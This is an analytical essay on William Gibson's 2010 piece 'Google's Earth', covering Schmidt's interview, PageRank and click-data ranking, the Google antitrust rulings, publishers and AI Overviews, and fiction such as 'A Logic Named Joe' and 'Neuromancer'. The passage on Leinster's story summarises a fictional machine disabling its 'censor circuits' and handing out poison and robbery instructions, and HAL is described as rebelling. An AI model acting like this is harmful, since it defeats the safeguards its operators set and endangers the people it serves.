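# William Gibson's essay "Google's Earth" (2010): Google as an intelligence made of its users

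## What the essay says and what prompted it

"Google's Earth" is an opinion essay of about nine hundred words by the novelist William Gibson. The New York Times published it online on 31 August 2010 and in print the next day. Gibson argues that artificial intelligence has already arrived as Google's search system, a form that science fiction failed to foresee. He says the system is made up of its users, who help it watch them but have no part in running it.

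Gibson is best known for the word "cyberspace". The literary scholar Steven Jones (2016), in *The Emergence of the Digital Humanities (as the Network Is Everting)*, traces it to the 1982 story "Burning Chrome", where Gibson combined "cybernetics" and "space" into a brand name for an imaginary network device. His first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), made the word famous. Cyberspace meant the world's computer network imagined as a separate place, a glowing landscape of data that people entered by leaving their bodies behind. Gibson got the idea from watching players in video arcades, who leaned into the machines as if they wanted to be on the other side of the screen. By 2010 he was writing novels set more or less in the present, and his newest, *Zero History*, was about to come out.

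Google was then almost twelve years old. Its search engine handled most web searches in the United States and Europe, and nearly all its revenue came from advertising. It also stored people's email, photographs and documents. It already suggested ways to finish a question while the user was still typing the third word, as an essay in the New York Review (2011) describes. Over the previous year, the company had stopped censoring its search results for mainland China and moved that service to Hong Kong. It had also launched Buzz, a social network that revealed whom Gmail users emailed most often. "Nobody was harmed," its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said of Buzz. Ryan Chittum of the Columbia Journalism Review collected this remark with several others like it.

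### Schmidt's interview

Gibson was answering Schmidt's interview with Wall Street Journal columnist Holman Jenkins, which the paper ran on 14 August 2010. The interview alarmed some readers, but Technology Liberation Front's *Google's Schmidt on Targeted Ads, Monetization & the Future of News* (2010), a post from the same day, called it "terrific" and endorsed Schmidt's view that targeted advertising was the only way to pay for news. Most of the argument that followed was about two other passages in the interview.

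In one of them Schmidt was explaining where search might go next. One possibility was that Google would run more and more searches for people without their typing anything. He thought most people did not really want Google to answer their questions. "They want Google to tell them what they should be doing next." If you were walking down a street, he said, Google would know from the information it had collected "roughly who you are", what you cared about and who your friends were. It would also know where you were to within a foot. Jenkins wrote that Schmidt left the listener to imagine what Google might do with this, and gave examples of his own. A person who needed milk would get a reminder near a place that sold it. Google might also mention that a store ahead had a collection of horse-racing posters, or that a 19th-century murder the person had been reading about took place on the next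 block.

Nicholas Carr replied the same day on his blog, Rough Type. His post, *Brave New Google*, described all this as a plan to replace human agency with automated data processing.

In the other passage, about young people, Schmidt said he did not believe that society understood what happens when "everything is available, knowable and recorded by everyone all the time". Jenkins then reported that Schmidt had predicted, "apparently seriously", that every young person would one day be entitled to change his or her name on reaching adulthood, to disown the youthful misbehaviour stored on friends' social media pages. Moe (2010), in *Google CEO*, took this as a forecast and joked that changing one's name would join college and voting among the rites of growing up.

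It is hard to tell whether Schmidt meant the name-change remark seriously. On 21 September he appeared on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical television show (Weintraub 2010, *Google CEO Eric Schmidt visits the Colbert Report*). He said of the remark, "It was a joke," and added that it wasn't a very good one (Los Angeles Times 2010, *Google CEO Schmidt gets the Colbert treatment*). Jenkins was in the room and thought Schmidt was serious, but TechRadar's *Schmidt says changing identities comment 'was a joke'* points out that Jenkins printed no verbatim quotation, so there are no exact words to judge by. Schmidt disowned the idea only after five weeks of ridicule. Gibson, writing three weeks before the television appearance, had only Jenkins's version and treated it as a real suggestion.

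A third claim in the interview got less attention but bears directly on Gibson's later argument. Schmidt said that privacy regulation was unnecessary because users would leave the minute Google did anything with their information that they found "creepy". Chittum doubted this, writing that a person with a thousand photographs in Picasa, Google's photo service, or ten years of email in Gmail could not leave so easily, and that the purpose of the services was to keep such people.

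### The argument in order

Gibson opens with Schmidt's remark about what people "should be doing next" and asks whether it is right. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Premise: people do want Google to tell them what to do next. Gibson agrees with Schmidt here, though he adds that the agreement comes with complicated qualifications.

2. Premise: science fiction imagined the adviser as a genie, a single self-contained thing. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose advice seems reliable until it malfunctions. A person could imagine owning a HAL, or getting one with the job.

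3. Premise: Google is nothing like that. It is "a distributed entity, a two-way membrane", through which people look at the world and the world looks back at them. It also consists of its users, since every search adds a little to it, and Gibson compares it to a coral reef built of human minds and what they produce. Conclusion: artificial intelligence has come in a shape that nobody imagined.

4. Premise: Google does not belong to the people who compose it. They supply its content without pay, and a corporation owns the result. Conclusion: they resent from Google the advice that they would take from a genie. If someone asked for a place to have dinner and a private genie suggested a film instead, Gibson supposes, that person would be intrigued and go. If Google did the same, the person would be annoyed and search again.

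5. Premise: cyberspace has "everted", or turned inside out, so that the network is no longer a place people visit and has spread into the physical world. Conclusion: Google is now "a central and evolving structural unit" of the world as well as of the network. Empires and nation-states used to play that part, but none of them was an organ through which the whole species perceived things.

6. Conclusion: Google's users are its watchers, its watched and its subjects. Gibson rejects the usual comparison with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with one unseen inspector at the centre, because in Google the people under observation also do the observing. They belong to "a post-geographical, post-national super-state" that can refuse China or accommodate it as profit and strategy dictate. They take no part in such decisions, and so they are citizens without rights.

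7. Premise: law arrives after the technology. Gibson says this halfway through and returns to it near the end, where the name-change remark serves as his example. Conclusion: companies like Google build the structures of the future and leave lawmakers to clear up the consequences as best they can.

The essay never names one of these as its thesis, and its first readers disagreed about which it was. One reader in MetaFilter's *Cyberspace has everted* (2010), a discussion thread from the morning of 1 September, chose the sentence that describes people as "at once the surveilled and the individual retinal cells of the surveillant". Engadget's *William Gibson* (2010) put artificial intelligence in the headline. Andrew Leonard, in Salon's *William Gibson jacks into Google's cool menace* (2010), was most taken with the bargain in which people give up some privacy for help finding things.

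Leonard also offers some evidence for the opening premise, while Gibson offers none. The day before, Leonard's Twitter feed had been full of talk about Priority Inbox, a new Gmail feature that worked out which correspondents a person cared about and moved important messages to the top. Leonard wrote that he wanted the feature but bristled at the idea that Google could work out his priorities without his help. This is one columnist's reaction, and sorting email is a mild kind of advice, but his response is very close to the mixture of appetite and resentment that Gibson describes.

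The dinner-and-film example is weaker because it does not match what Schmidt had in mind. Gibson imagines a person who asks for one thing and gets another. In Schmidt's example, the person on the street hasn't asked for anything, so a reminder about milk overrides no request. There may be good reason to dislike such reminders, since Google would have to track where people are and what they have been reading to send them, but that is an objection to being watched rather than contradicted. Gibson discusses being watched two paragraphs later but never connects it with the advice.

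The premise that cyberspace has turned inside out is largely metaphorical. Gibson had introduced it in his 2007 novel *Spook Country*, in which an artist dates the change to 1 May 2000, the day the United States government gave the public the accurate satellite positioning it had kept for the military. Jones prefers a slower shift between about 2004 and 2008, when Facebook gained a mass audience, Google let outside programmers build on its maps, and Apple introduced the iPhone. He also points to a character's remark in the novel that there never was any cyberspace, only a way of looking at where people were headed. On that reading, nothing has literally turned inside out. People used to picture the network as somewhere else, and now they carry it with them and use it for things like finding a restaurant.

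Brian Lennon, a professor of English and comparative literature, thought even this too generous. Reviewing an earlier book by Jones on the same theme, he complained that the evidence for a great cultural shift consisted of a list of gadgets and the fact that people were talking about them. This seems a fair objection to dating a change in "perception" to particular years. But Gibson doesn't need to show as much as Jones does. By 2010 a great many people depended on Google to find their way around physical places and to learn what was in them, which makes Google part of how the world works in the sense his conclusion requires.

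The largest step in the essay is the one to "citizens without rights", and Gibson doesn't argue for it. Contributing to something does not by itself entitle people to govern it. Shoppers add to a supermarket's knowledge of what sells, but few of them expect a vote on its board. To treat contributors as citizens, Gibson also needs the premise that Google has something like a state's power over its users. His only support for that is the mention of China, which shows Google dealing with a state more than ruling over anyone. Schmidt had in effect already replied that users are customers and can leave. The strength of that reply depends largely on how hard it is to leave. Chittum's example of the man with ten years of email supports Gibson here, and it is a better argument than any Gibson gives.

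### What Gibson asserts and what he is joking about

Only one passage is plainly a joke. After describing the name-change idea, Gibson proposes that Google issue children temporary identities that lapse when they grow up. He follows the proposal to its absurd consequences, then admits that he does not find it realistic. The remarks before and after the joke are serious. He expects that Google could and eventually would connect an adult with a disowned childhood. He also expects that people who have been indiscreet online will have to live with it, while cleverer ones hide behind pseudonyms and relayed connections. He ends by predicting that Google will help people decide what to do next even more than it did in 2010.

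Most of the essay's memorable phrases are metaphors that have to be restated plainly before anyone can test them. Describing Google as a coral reef amounts to claiming that what users write and search for improves its search results. Describing users as retinal cells means that Google gathers information largely from what they do. "Super-state" is the hardest to restate. At a minimum, it means that a company now makes decisions people associate with governments, and that the people affected have no formal say in them. Gibson also praises Google as a tool on the order of the flint hand axe, which doesn't fit well with the other metaphors because an axe belongs to whoever is holding it.

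Readers have differed over how dark the essay is. Leonard found it "equal parts menacing and cool", like Gibson's novels. Lennon mentioned its "modest and rather opportunistic gloom" in passing. He did not explain "opportunistic", but Gibson's new novel was days from publication. "Modest" seems right, because Gibson proposes no law or boycott and does not claim that Google has done anything wrong.

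### The essay and the 2012 collection

"Google's Earth" is not in Gibson's only book of non-fiction, *Distrust That Particular Flavor* (G. P. Putnam's Sons, 2012), although accounts of the essay sometimes place it there. The library catalogue entry for the book lists all twenty-six pieces without it, and a review in World Literature Today gives the same number of pieces. The mistake is easy to make because the collection includes "The Road to Oceania", a 2003 New York Times opinion piece about George Orwell and surveillance, and ends with "Googling the Cyborg", a talk Gibson gave in Vancouver in February 2008. In that talk he had already argued that the real merger of people and machines was the network they were building together.

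## Google as a thing made of its users

In *Google's Earth*, Gibson (2010) sums up what Google consists of in one line, calling it "made of us, a sort of coral reef of human minds and their products". That line combines at least three claims. People made the content that Google searches. People's choices also decide the order in which Google lists that content. The boldest claim is that the whole therefore amounts to a kind of mind, which Gibson needs to call Google artificial intelligence.

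In 2010, people had written nearly everything on the web that was worth finding, so the claim about content is easy to defend. But people also wrote every book in a public library, and nobody thinks a library is an artificial intelligence. If Google was something new, it must have been because of how it ranked things or what its parts formed together.

Gibson's reef image fits Google's search rankings better than it fits the idea of Google as a mind. Coral polyps are tiny animals that leave limestone skeletons behind, and over centuries the skeletons pile up into a reef with a thin living layer on top. The polyps build the reef without intending to, much as someone who searches for a plumber leaves a record that slightly changes what the next person finds. But a reef doesn't think, so Gibson has to rely on something else for the claim about a mind.

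### An older idea of Gibson's

Gibson had been describing people and their machines as a single organism for years. In his talk "Googling the Cyborg" he complains that science fiction took the cyborg too literally, as a person with metal parts. He says the real cyborg was already arriving in 1952, when he watched the robots in an old film serial on a wooden television set. Through film, radio and television, he says, the human species was growing "an extended communal nervous system" that let people see distant events and hear the voices of the dead. He later names the internet as his cybernetic organism and says that everyone who takes part in it is physically part of it.

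The evidence for the talk's date, February 2008, is indirect. *Relationships between science and fiction*, a blog post that reprints it, gives only the year. The Vancouver Institute's *Mr. William Gibson Lecture* announces an evening with him on 9 February but doesn't name a subject. Some of the wording looks older, since Gibson mentions Sony's robot dog, Aibo, as a product still on the market, and Sony stopped making it in 2006. The central idea is older too. Rosenberg (2003), in *It's not a natural thing to see the dead*, quotes a speech in which Gibson spoke of humanity spinning "a sort of extended prosthetic mass nervous-system".

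His argument that the union is physical is not very strong. He says that the electrons streaming from the screen into a child's eye are as physical as the child's neurons. Milan, in *Googling the Cyborg*, points out that a television sends out photons, not electrons, and rightly adds that this hardly matters. But light also travels from a newspaper to its reader, so by the same reasoning the reader would be physically joined to the newspaper.

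Google plays only a small part in the talk. Gibson uses it to look up the dates of old serials. He also sees it foreshadowed in the memex, a desk for storing and retrieving documents that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. The organism in the talk has no owner. In the 2010 essay, Gibson applied what he had said about the internet to a company that searches it. This let him make his political point about ownership, but it also exposed him to the complaint that he had confused Google with the internet.

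### Rankings made from links

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, gives real support to the claim that people's choices determine the results. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded the company, devised it at Stanford University in the 1990s. They treated a link from one page to another as a vote. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to several others splits its vote equally among them. On a web of N pages, the score of page p is

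PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The damping factor, d, is usually 0.85. The formula can model a reader who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to any page at random. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends there in the long run. Since each score depends on others, a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

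Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d at 0.85, every page gets 0.05 from random jumps. A's score is 0.388, and B gets half of A's vote, so B's score is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.388/2, or 0.215. C has the highest score because it gets the other half of A's vote and all of B's. Now B's author adds a link to A.

| Page | Score before the new link | Score after it |
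|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.234 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.333 |

B's vote is now split evenly between A and C, which reverses the top two. One person caused this by editing one page, and nobody at Google had to decide anything about A or C.

On a web of billions of pages, a single link from an obscure site changes almost nothing, which roughly fits Gibson's word "minuscule". The more serious difficulty is that PageRank counts only the choices of people who publish web pages. Someone who searched ten times a day but never made a link contributed nothing to it, whereas Gibson says that "our every search" adds something to Google. For that to be true, Google has to learn from the searches themselves.

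### Rankings made from clicks

Click data are records of what people search for and which results they choose. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft, a witness in the American government's monopoly case against Google, explained that a result is probably good if earlier users who typed the same query clicked on it and stayed to read it, and probably not if they came straight back. A search engine can record this and move the good result up.

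Google has a system called Navboost that does this with thirteen months of user data. *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, part of the plaintiffs' account of the evidence, also quotes an internal Google document that attributes the company's "magic" to a two-way dialogue with its users. The document's author wrote that with every query, Google gives out some knowledge and gets a little back: "After a few hundred billion rounds, we start lookin' pretty smart!" The plaintiffs chose the quotation to help their case, but the words are Google's, and they are close to Gibson's "two-way membrane".

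In August 2024 a US district court held that Google had unlawfully monopolised search, largely through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024). The judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing would need more than seventeen years to gather the user data that Google collects in thirteen months. Mehta also found that Google uses this data at every stage of search, from choosing which pages to collect to ranking the results. Google argued that extra data brings diminishing returns. This must be partly true for common queries, since the millionth click on a weather forecast adds very little, but when only a few people have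 ever asked something, each of them makes a noticeable difference.

Click data therefore fit Gibson's "every search" much better than links do. They also show that small contributions are valuable when pooled, which Gibson asserted without evidence. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, described how Google had paid billions to be the default search engine where people start their searches. He ordered it to share some of its user-interaction data and part of its search index with qualified competitors, but not its advertising data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not settle the details of the judgment until its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December.

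Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding reversed and argues in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They also disagree about what the existing order requires. In Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google accuses the enforcers of demanding more than Mehta intended.

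Even if the order survives, it gives no payment or vote to the people whose clicks Google recorded. It passes a record of their behaviour from one company to several others. This may well improve search, and more competition would make it easier to leave Google, but it is a remedy for Google's rivals rather than for the users Gibson was concerned about.

### Only an index?

Some of the best objections to the essay appeared within hours, in the MetaFilter thread. A commenter called Nelson thought Gibson was giving Google too much mystique. He described it as a search engine, with indexed text from the web, retrieval algorithms that engineers had tuned over the years, and software to spread the work over thousands of machines. It was very good technology, he wrote, "but it's not a genie". Gibson had also said that Google wasn't a genie, but the rest of the objection still applies to his essay.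 If Google is an index plus some formulas, calling it a reef of minds may be only a grand way to describe a catalogue.

The best reply came from a commenter, zippy, who said he did this sort of work for a living. He accepted that to an engineer Google was just another search engine, but said it also had people's email, address books, maps and phones, and learned by observing what hundreds of millions of them did. Another commenter, XMLicious, compared one person's data to a single neutrino passing through a detector, which is too little to learn from, but said everyone's data together might reveal things nobody had ever known. The evidence at the trial supports them. Google improves because people look things up in it, unlike an ordinary catalogue.

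A fourth commenter wrote, "I think he's confused Google with the Internet," and another said the essay would read about the same with "Facebook" in place of "Google." They are right about the content. Google copies and indexes pages that belong to the web. If Google closed tomorrow, those pages would still be there, but no one else could use its accumulated record of what people searched for and chose. That record is the part of the reef that is Google's, and Gibson's argument would have been tighter if he had kept to it.

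None of this makes Google a mind, though the historian of technology George Dyson had been tempted by the idea that it was one five years before Gibson's essay. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) recalled a visit to Google at which one of his hosts said the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI". Dyson described the search engine as a map that people filled in as they searched for meaningful things and followed meaningful paths. This is very close to Gibson's image of a reef, but Dyson did not say that the AI had arrived. He called Google a cathedral "awaiting its soul" and expected the larger change to come when programs began to act on the map themselves.

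Dyson's caution seems right. A program that gets better at a task by learning from data is artificial intelligence in the ordinary engineering sense, and Google search qualified in 2010. It was also a case of collective intelligence, since it pooled many people's judgments to answer questions that few of them could have answered alone. Users supplied most of the evidence, but Google's engineers decided what counted as a good answer. If they had chosen to reward results that kept people clicking longest, the same clicks would have produced different rankings. The company's control over that choice fits poorly with the idea of Google as a mind made of its users.

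### Horning and the general intellect

Rob Horning, an editor of the New Inquiry, thought Gibson had described something real but misnamed it. In The Society Pages' *The Google Matrix*, written when Google was changing its privacy policy, he argues that Gibson's reef sounds less like artificial intelligence than like Marx's "general intellect". Marx used the term for a society's shared knowledge once it has been built into machinery and become a force of production. Later Marxists such as Paolo Virno widened it to include imagination, informal know-how and everyday talk. On this view, even looking things up for pleasure is work. Horning writes that Google manages "to take human curiosity and turn it into capital".

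This explains why Google is not ours although we supply it, which Gibson finds "confusing" but does not explain. A Marxist would not find it confusing, because a factory doesn't belong to the people who work in it either. Horning also gives a reason why the company would want to tell people what to do next. Each suggestion leads to more searching, which produces more data and more room for advertisements.

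But a system can be both general intellect and artificial intelligence, because Marx's term concerns where a machine's knowledge came from and who profits from it, while "artificial intelligence" concerns what the machine can do. Language models, which companies train on vast amounts of human writing, are a later example of both. Horning's version is also too broad, because if all consumption of information is production, then watching television is work too, and Google is no longer special.

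Gibson's claim that Google "doesn't end lines of inquiry" is less convincing. Parakhin's testimony suggests otherwise, at least about ranking. A click followed by a quick return to the results counts against a page, and a click that ends the search counts in its favour. Google made money from advertisements, so it had a reason to encourage more searches, but it had to satisfy people to get them.

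### Unpaid content-providers

Gibson calls users Google's "unpaid content-providers". The MetaFilter commenter l33tpolicywonk replied that this was true only in the sense that people with telephones provide unpaid content to the printers of the phone book. He said that he gave Google his attention and some information about what people search for, and got search results in return, which left both sides better off without any money changing hands. Another commenter, Stagger Lee, answered that users had little power as consumers because they were the product Google sold to advertisers.

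The reply about a fair trade is a good one for people who only search, because a free search engine is worth far more than one person's clicks. The 2024 ruling weakens this reply somewhat, since a bargain is less clearly voluntary when one side has unlawfully protected its monopoly, but it doesn't imply that Google owes each user money.

For years, people who write and publish web pages had a different bargain with Google, which copied their work and sent them readers. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results for American users. These draw on publishers' pages and often make it unnecessary to visit them. In a Pew Research Center study of about 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when such a summary appeared and in 15% when it didn't. The AI answers may not account for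 the whole gap, because questions with short factual answers may be more likely to produce a summary, and people may click less after those anyway. Still, the gap is large and consistent with publishers' complaints.

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025. It argued that Google used its monopoly to make publishers supply material for its AI answers if they wanted to appear in search. Google replied that the answers made search more useful and sent traffic to a greater variety of sites. Three months later the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' work for AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, and Google said it was exploring ways to let sites do so.

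The dispute over refusal bears most directly on Gibson's essay. In 2025 a publisher could tell Google not to train its separate Gemini models on the publisher's pages. But to keep those pages out of AI answers in search, the publisher had to give up the text preview under its links or disappear from the results. The phone-book comparison fails here because a phone book helps callers reach the people listed in it, while a publisher whose articles Google has summarised may lose the visits that used to pay for writing them.

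Most publishers are companies, however, so they are not quite Gibson's "us", and paying them does not necessarily pay the people whose work they sell. Reddit, a discussion site that consists almost entirely of its users' posts, licensed those posts to Google in 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, but the people who wrote them are still unpaid.

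## Whether AI turned out to be a genie or a reef

HAL 9000 is a genie in nearly every respect. It runs one spaceship and speaks in one calm voice, and an astronaut shuts it down by removing modules in a single room. A twin machine on Earth reaches a different diagnosis of a fault, so the two are clearly not parts of one intelligence. Google in 2010 had no voice and could not be shut down from a single room. It ran on computers in many places, drew on what its users wrote and did, and belonged to a company rather than to the person asking it a question.

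Gibson's contrast between a genie and a distributed entity involves four differences: where the thing runs, whether it speaks as one character, what goes into it, and who controls it. A machine could resemble HAL in some of these ways and Google in others, and fiction had depicted such machines long before 2010.

### What fiction had already imagined

The best evidence against Gibson's claim that "science fiction never imagined Google" is *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), a comic story by Will F. Jenkins under the pen name Murray Leinster. In the story, every home has a "logic", a screen with keys. Each logic connects to the "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts that is linked to similar buildings all over the country. People use their logics to check the weather and share prices, make video calls and get the children's homework done. The Computer History Museum compares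 these logics to today's personal computers.

Joe is a logic that leaves the factory with a flaw too small to measure. It begins to rearrange the tank's circuits, and soon every logic in town is advertising a new service that is "not only consultive but directive". The service tells a drunk how to sober up and a bank president how to rob his own bank. When a man asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife, it invents a poison and tells him that no human experiment has discovered it. Joe has disabled the tank's "censor circuits", which are supposed to block such questions. The service also reveals people's debts, ages and arrests to anyone who types in their names. When the narrator, a repairman, begs an engineer to shut down the tank, the engineer replies that people have forgotten how to run a civilization without it.

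Leinster had imagined the searching, the loss of privacy and the dependence. He had even imagined something like Eric Schmidt's idea that people want to be told what to do next, although Joe waits for a question before giving instructions. One part of the plot comes close to Gibson's claim that Google is made of its users. A woman asks how to find the repairman, an old boyfriend she calls Ducky, but his logic is unlisted, so Joe starts asking everyone who uses a logic for their name. When the repairman types his, Joe asks whether anyone ever called him Ducky, and then connects them. Joe uses one person's answer to answer another person's question, which is roughly what Google does with clicks.

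But the intelligence in the story is in a single machine. The repairman works out that the tank cannot start anything by itself, asks a coin-operated logic where the unusual machine is, and gets the address. He replaces Joe with an ordinary logic and puts Joe in his cellar. The directive service stops, but the tank goes on working as before. Leinster's network is distributed, but his thinking machine is a genie plugged into it. Franson's review of the story, *A Logic Named Joe*, uses it against writers who say that science fiction never predicted the personal computer or the Web. He is right about both, but the story doesn't quite refute the narrower claim that nobody had imagined an artificial intelligence composed of people.

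Gibson's first novel, *Neuromancer*, is a different kind of counterexample. In it, a rich family has built two artificial intelligences, and the law forbids them to merge. A hacker named Case helps them merge anyway. Afterwards, the merged AI speaks to him from the screen in his hotel room. "I'm the matrix, Case," it says, in a passage that *Digital Fate in relation to Identity* quotes, and it calls itself "the sum total of the works, the whole show". The matrix is the novel's name for the world's computer network, so this AI has no single body that anyone could carry down to a cellar. In where it runs, it is much closer to Google than Joe is.

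In other ways it is less like Google. It addresses Case as one self, with a face borrowed from a man he knew. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 24*, a study guide to the novel, it has been talking to others of its own kind, some of them elsewhere in the universe. It does not advise the public. There are people inside it, since Case later glimpses a dead girlfriend and a copy of himself in the network, but these are a few stored individuals. Nobody's everyday activity goes into making the AI. By 1984, then, Gibson had imagined artificial intelligence spread across a network, but not that ordinary people would supply the material for it by looking things up.

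### Gibson's doubts about AI

Gibson writes in the essay that "we never imagined that artificial intelligence would be like this", which implies that Google is an artificial intelligence without stating it outright. Engadget drew that conclusion on 2 September 2010, calling Google "artificial intelligence unlike any we have seen". On the same day, a website run by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects machines to overtake human intelligence, reprinted Gibson's lines on the subject.

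Gibson was more cautious when an interviewer asked him that month whether he saw Google becoming an AI. In io9's *William Gibson reveals a “secret experiment” in his Bridge Trilogy*, he replied that it would not become one "in the sense that we've imagined AI", and that he wasn't convinced anything ever would. He compared the idea to virtual reality, which people had once assumed would need goggles, gloves and padded rooms. He suggested that AI might turn out to be "something made up in large part of other human beings", which never slept or forgot anything. He thought this might be stranger than a clever computer that could argue it was sentient, and he found "super Google" the sexier idea.

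Gibson also called AI a myth, at least as most people understood it. He suggested that in thirty years people might be living with some unnamed thing, X, that some loved and others thought was ruining them, and that they would laugh at anyone who had expected intelligent computers. The interviewer remarked that people still pictured AI as a brain in a box, like a 1950s mainframe. Gibson pointed at the interviewer's laptop and said that it was a brain in a box, but that the intelligence was in what it was connected to.

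The interview makes the essay's claim easier to defend because it separates two meanings of AI. Google could be AI in the sense of a powerful new way of answering questions without being a conscious machine like those in films. The interview also shows how loosely Gibson used the reef image. Earlier in the conversation, he compared his readers to "the hive mind of a coral reef" because they tell him what a book means and he can use their answers in the next one. But he wrote the novels himself, with their help, and plainly didn't think his readers formed a mind that wrote them. By that comparison, Google's engineers would be the author and its users the readers.

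Ten years later, Gibson was still discussing AI with a human component, but that component was now one person's mind rather than millions of users. In *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"*, Kluger (2020) asked whether he expected a world partly populated by digital assistants like Eunice, the AI in his novel *Agency*. Gibson wasn't sure, but he mentioned a theory that a sentient AI was more likely to be a heavily modified human consciousness, in a living body, with all the capacities of the system. In a radio interview about the same novel, Connecticut Public's *William Gibson Says Today's Internet Is Nothing Like What He Envisioned*, he said he kept meeting people who expected the real change to come from an uploaded consciousness that existing AI would then augment. Both times he was reporting other people's ideas, though with evident interest.

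Neither idea has much to do with the reef, and Eunice has even less. She comes in a pair of eyeglasses, much as a genie comes in a bottle. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love a Superintelligent AI* notes that only one character, Rainey, seriously objects to putting a world under such a machine's direction. Gibson told Kluger that characters like Eunice were "really a longing for a better Siri or Alexa". He had described the same wish in 2010, when he wrote that everyone would like a private genie but had got Google instead.

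Both interviews took place almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and gave the public something much closer to the genie.

### Assistants made from other people's writing

A large language model starts as a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training software runs it on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people, and adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. The company developing the model then pays people to write good answers and compare the model's answers, and trains it to give the kind they prefer. In a further stage, the company trains the model on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions software can check. The customer gets a single assistant with a name and a fairly steady manner.

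On Gibson's distinction such an assistant comes out mixed, as the fictional machines did.

| System | Where it runs | Speaks as one character? | What goes into it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | One spaceship | Yes | Its makers' design and training | The mission's operators, until it rebels |
| Joe | One box, acting through a network | No | Recorded facts and users' answers | Nobody, until a repairman removes it |
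| The merged AI in *Neuromancer* | The whole network | Yes | Two AIs built by one family | Nobody |
| Google search in 2010 | Many data centres | No | Web pages, links and searches | Google |
| An AI assistant in 2026 | Usually many data centres | Yes | Human writing, human ratings and practice | Usually the company that runs it |

Gibson was most accurate about what an AI is made from. In 2010 the idea that one might be made largely out of human beings sounded fanciful, but it is now a fair description of how companies begin to build one. The novelist Bruce Sterling, who wrote *The Difference Engine* with Gibson, admitted in January 2026 that he had not anticipated machines that could talk, translate and make jokes. In an online discussion, *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky*, he called them "a kind of collective-intelligence papier-mache", an image very close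 to Gibson's coral reef.

Language models don't fully match Gibson's Google, which grows a little with every search. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so one person's question doesn't change the answer someone else gets later. Companies can use conversations to train future models, but this is slower, and many companies let users opt out.

The fullest case for seeing these systems as a reef is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in Science by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, four scholars in different fields. They compare large models with writing, printing, markets, bureaucracies and representative government, all of which let people use what many others know, and argue that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, sums up in one number what thousands of buyers and sellers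 know about their own needs and costs. Nobody thinks the market is a person, but it can still transform a society. A large model similarly summarises a great mass of human culture, drawn from text and images, in a form that people can query. On this view, researchers should study who gains and who loses from large models, as historians do with the printing press.

In *ChatGPT is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggests why a summary of culture might seem like somebody to talk to. He compares the model to a compressed photograph, which keeps the general picture and loses the exact detail. He argues that if ChatGPT had answered every question with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, people would have thought it only slightly better than a search engine. Because it paraphrases the material, it seems like a student who has understood the reading,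 which would explain why it can seem like a genie.

Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, traces the genie to philosophy rather than science fiction. He argues that AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from Locke and Kant, who pictured a self-sufficient individual reasoning alone, and kept it even when they moved from logical rules to neural networks. In his view, this idea leads them to misunderstand language models, which he regards as statistical models of human language on the Web. He prefers the tradition of J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, early computer scientists who wanted machines to help people think together.

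Halpin would agree with Gibson that people expected a separate mind and got something made from a multitude. But Gibson calls the result artificial intelligence, while Halpin treats collective intelligence as the alternative to it. Halpin also thinks that the real goal of AI is to manage people and preserve existing power relations. This claim about motives does not follow from the way models learn, since a hospital and an advertising agency could use the same model for different ends.

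### Answers that nobody had written down

A serious objection to all these readings is that where a mind got its materials doesn't settle what it can do with them. A mathematician learns from teachers and books, but nobody concludes that her theorems only summarize what she was taught. The objection is especially strong against Chiang's comparison, because a compressed photograph never contains anything that wasn't in front of the camera.

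By late 2026, strong evidence supported the objection. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version that a computer had checked line by line. The models had learned from human mathematics, but no human had written this proof for them to paraphrase. Practice on problems with checkable answers also weakens the link to human writing, because the model learns from its own successes and failures. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

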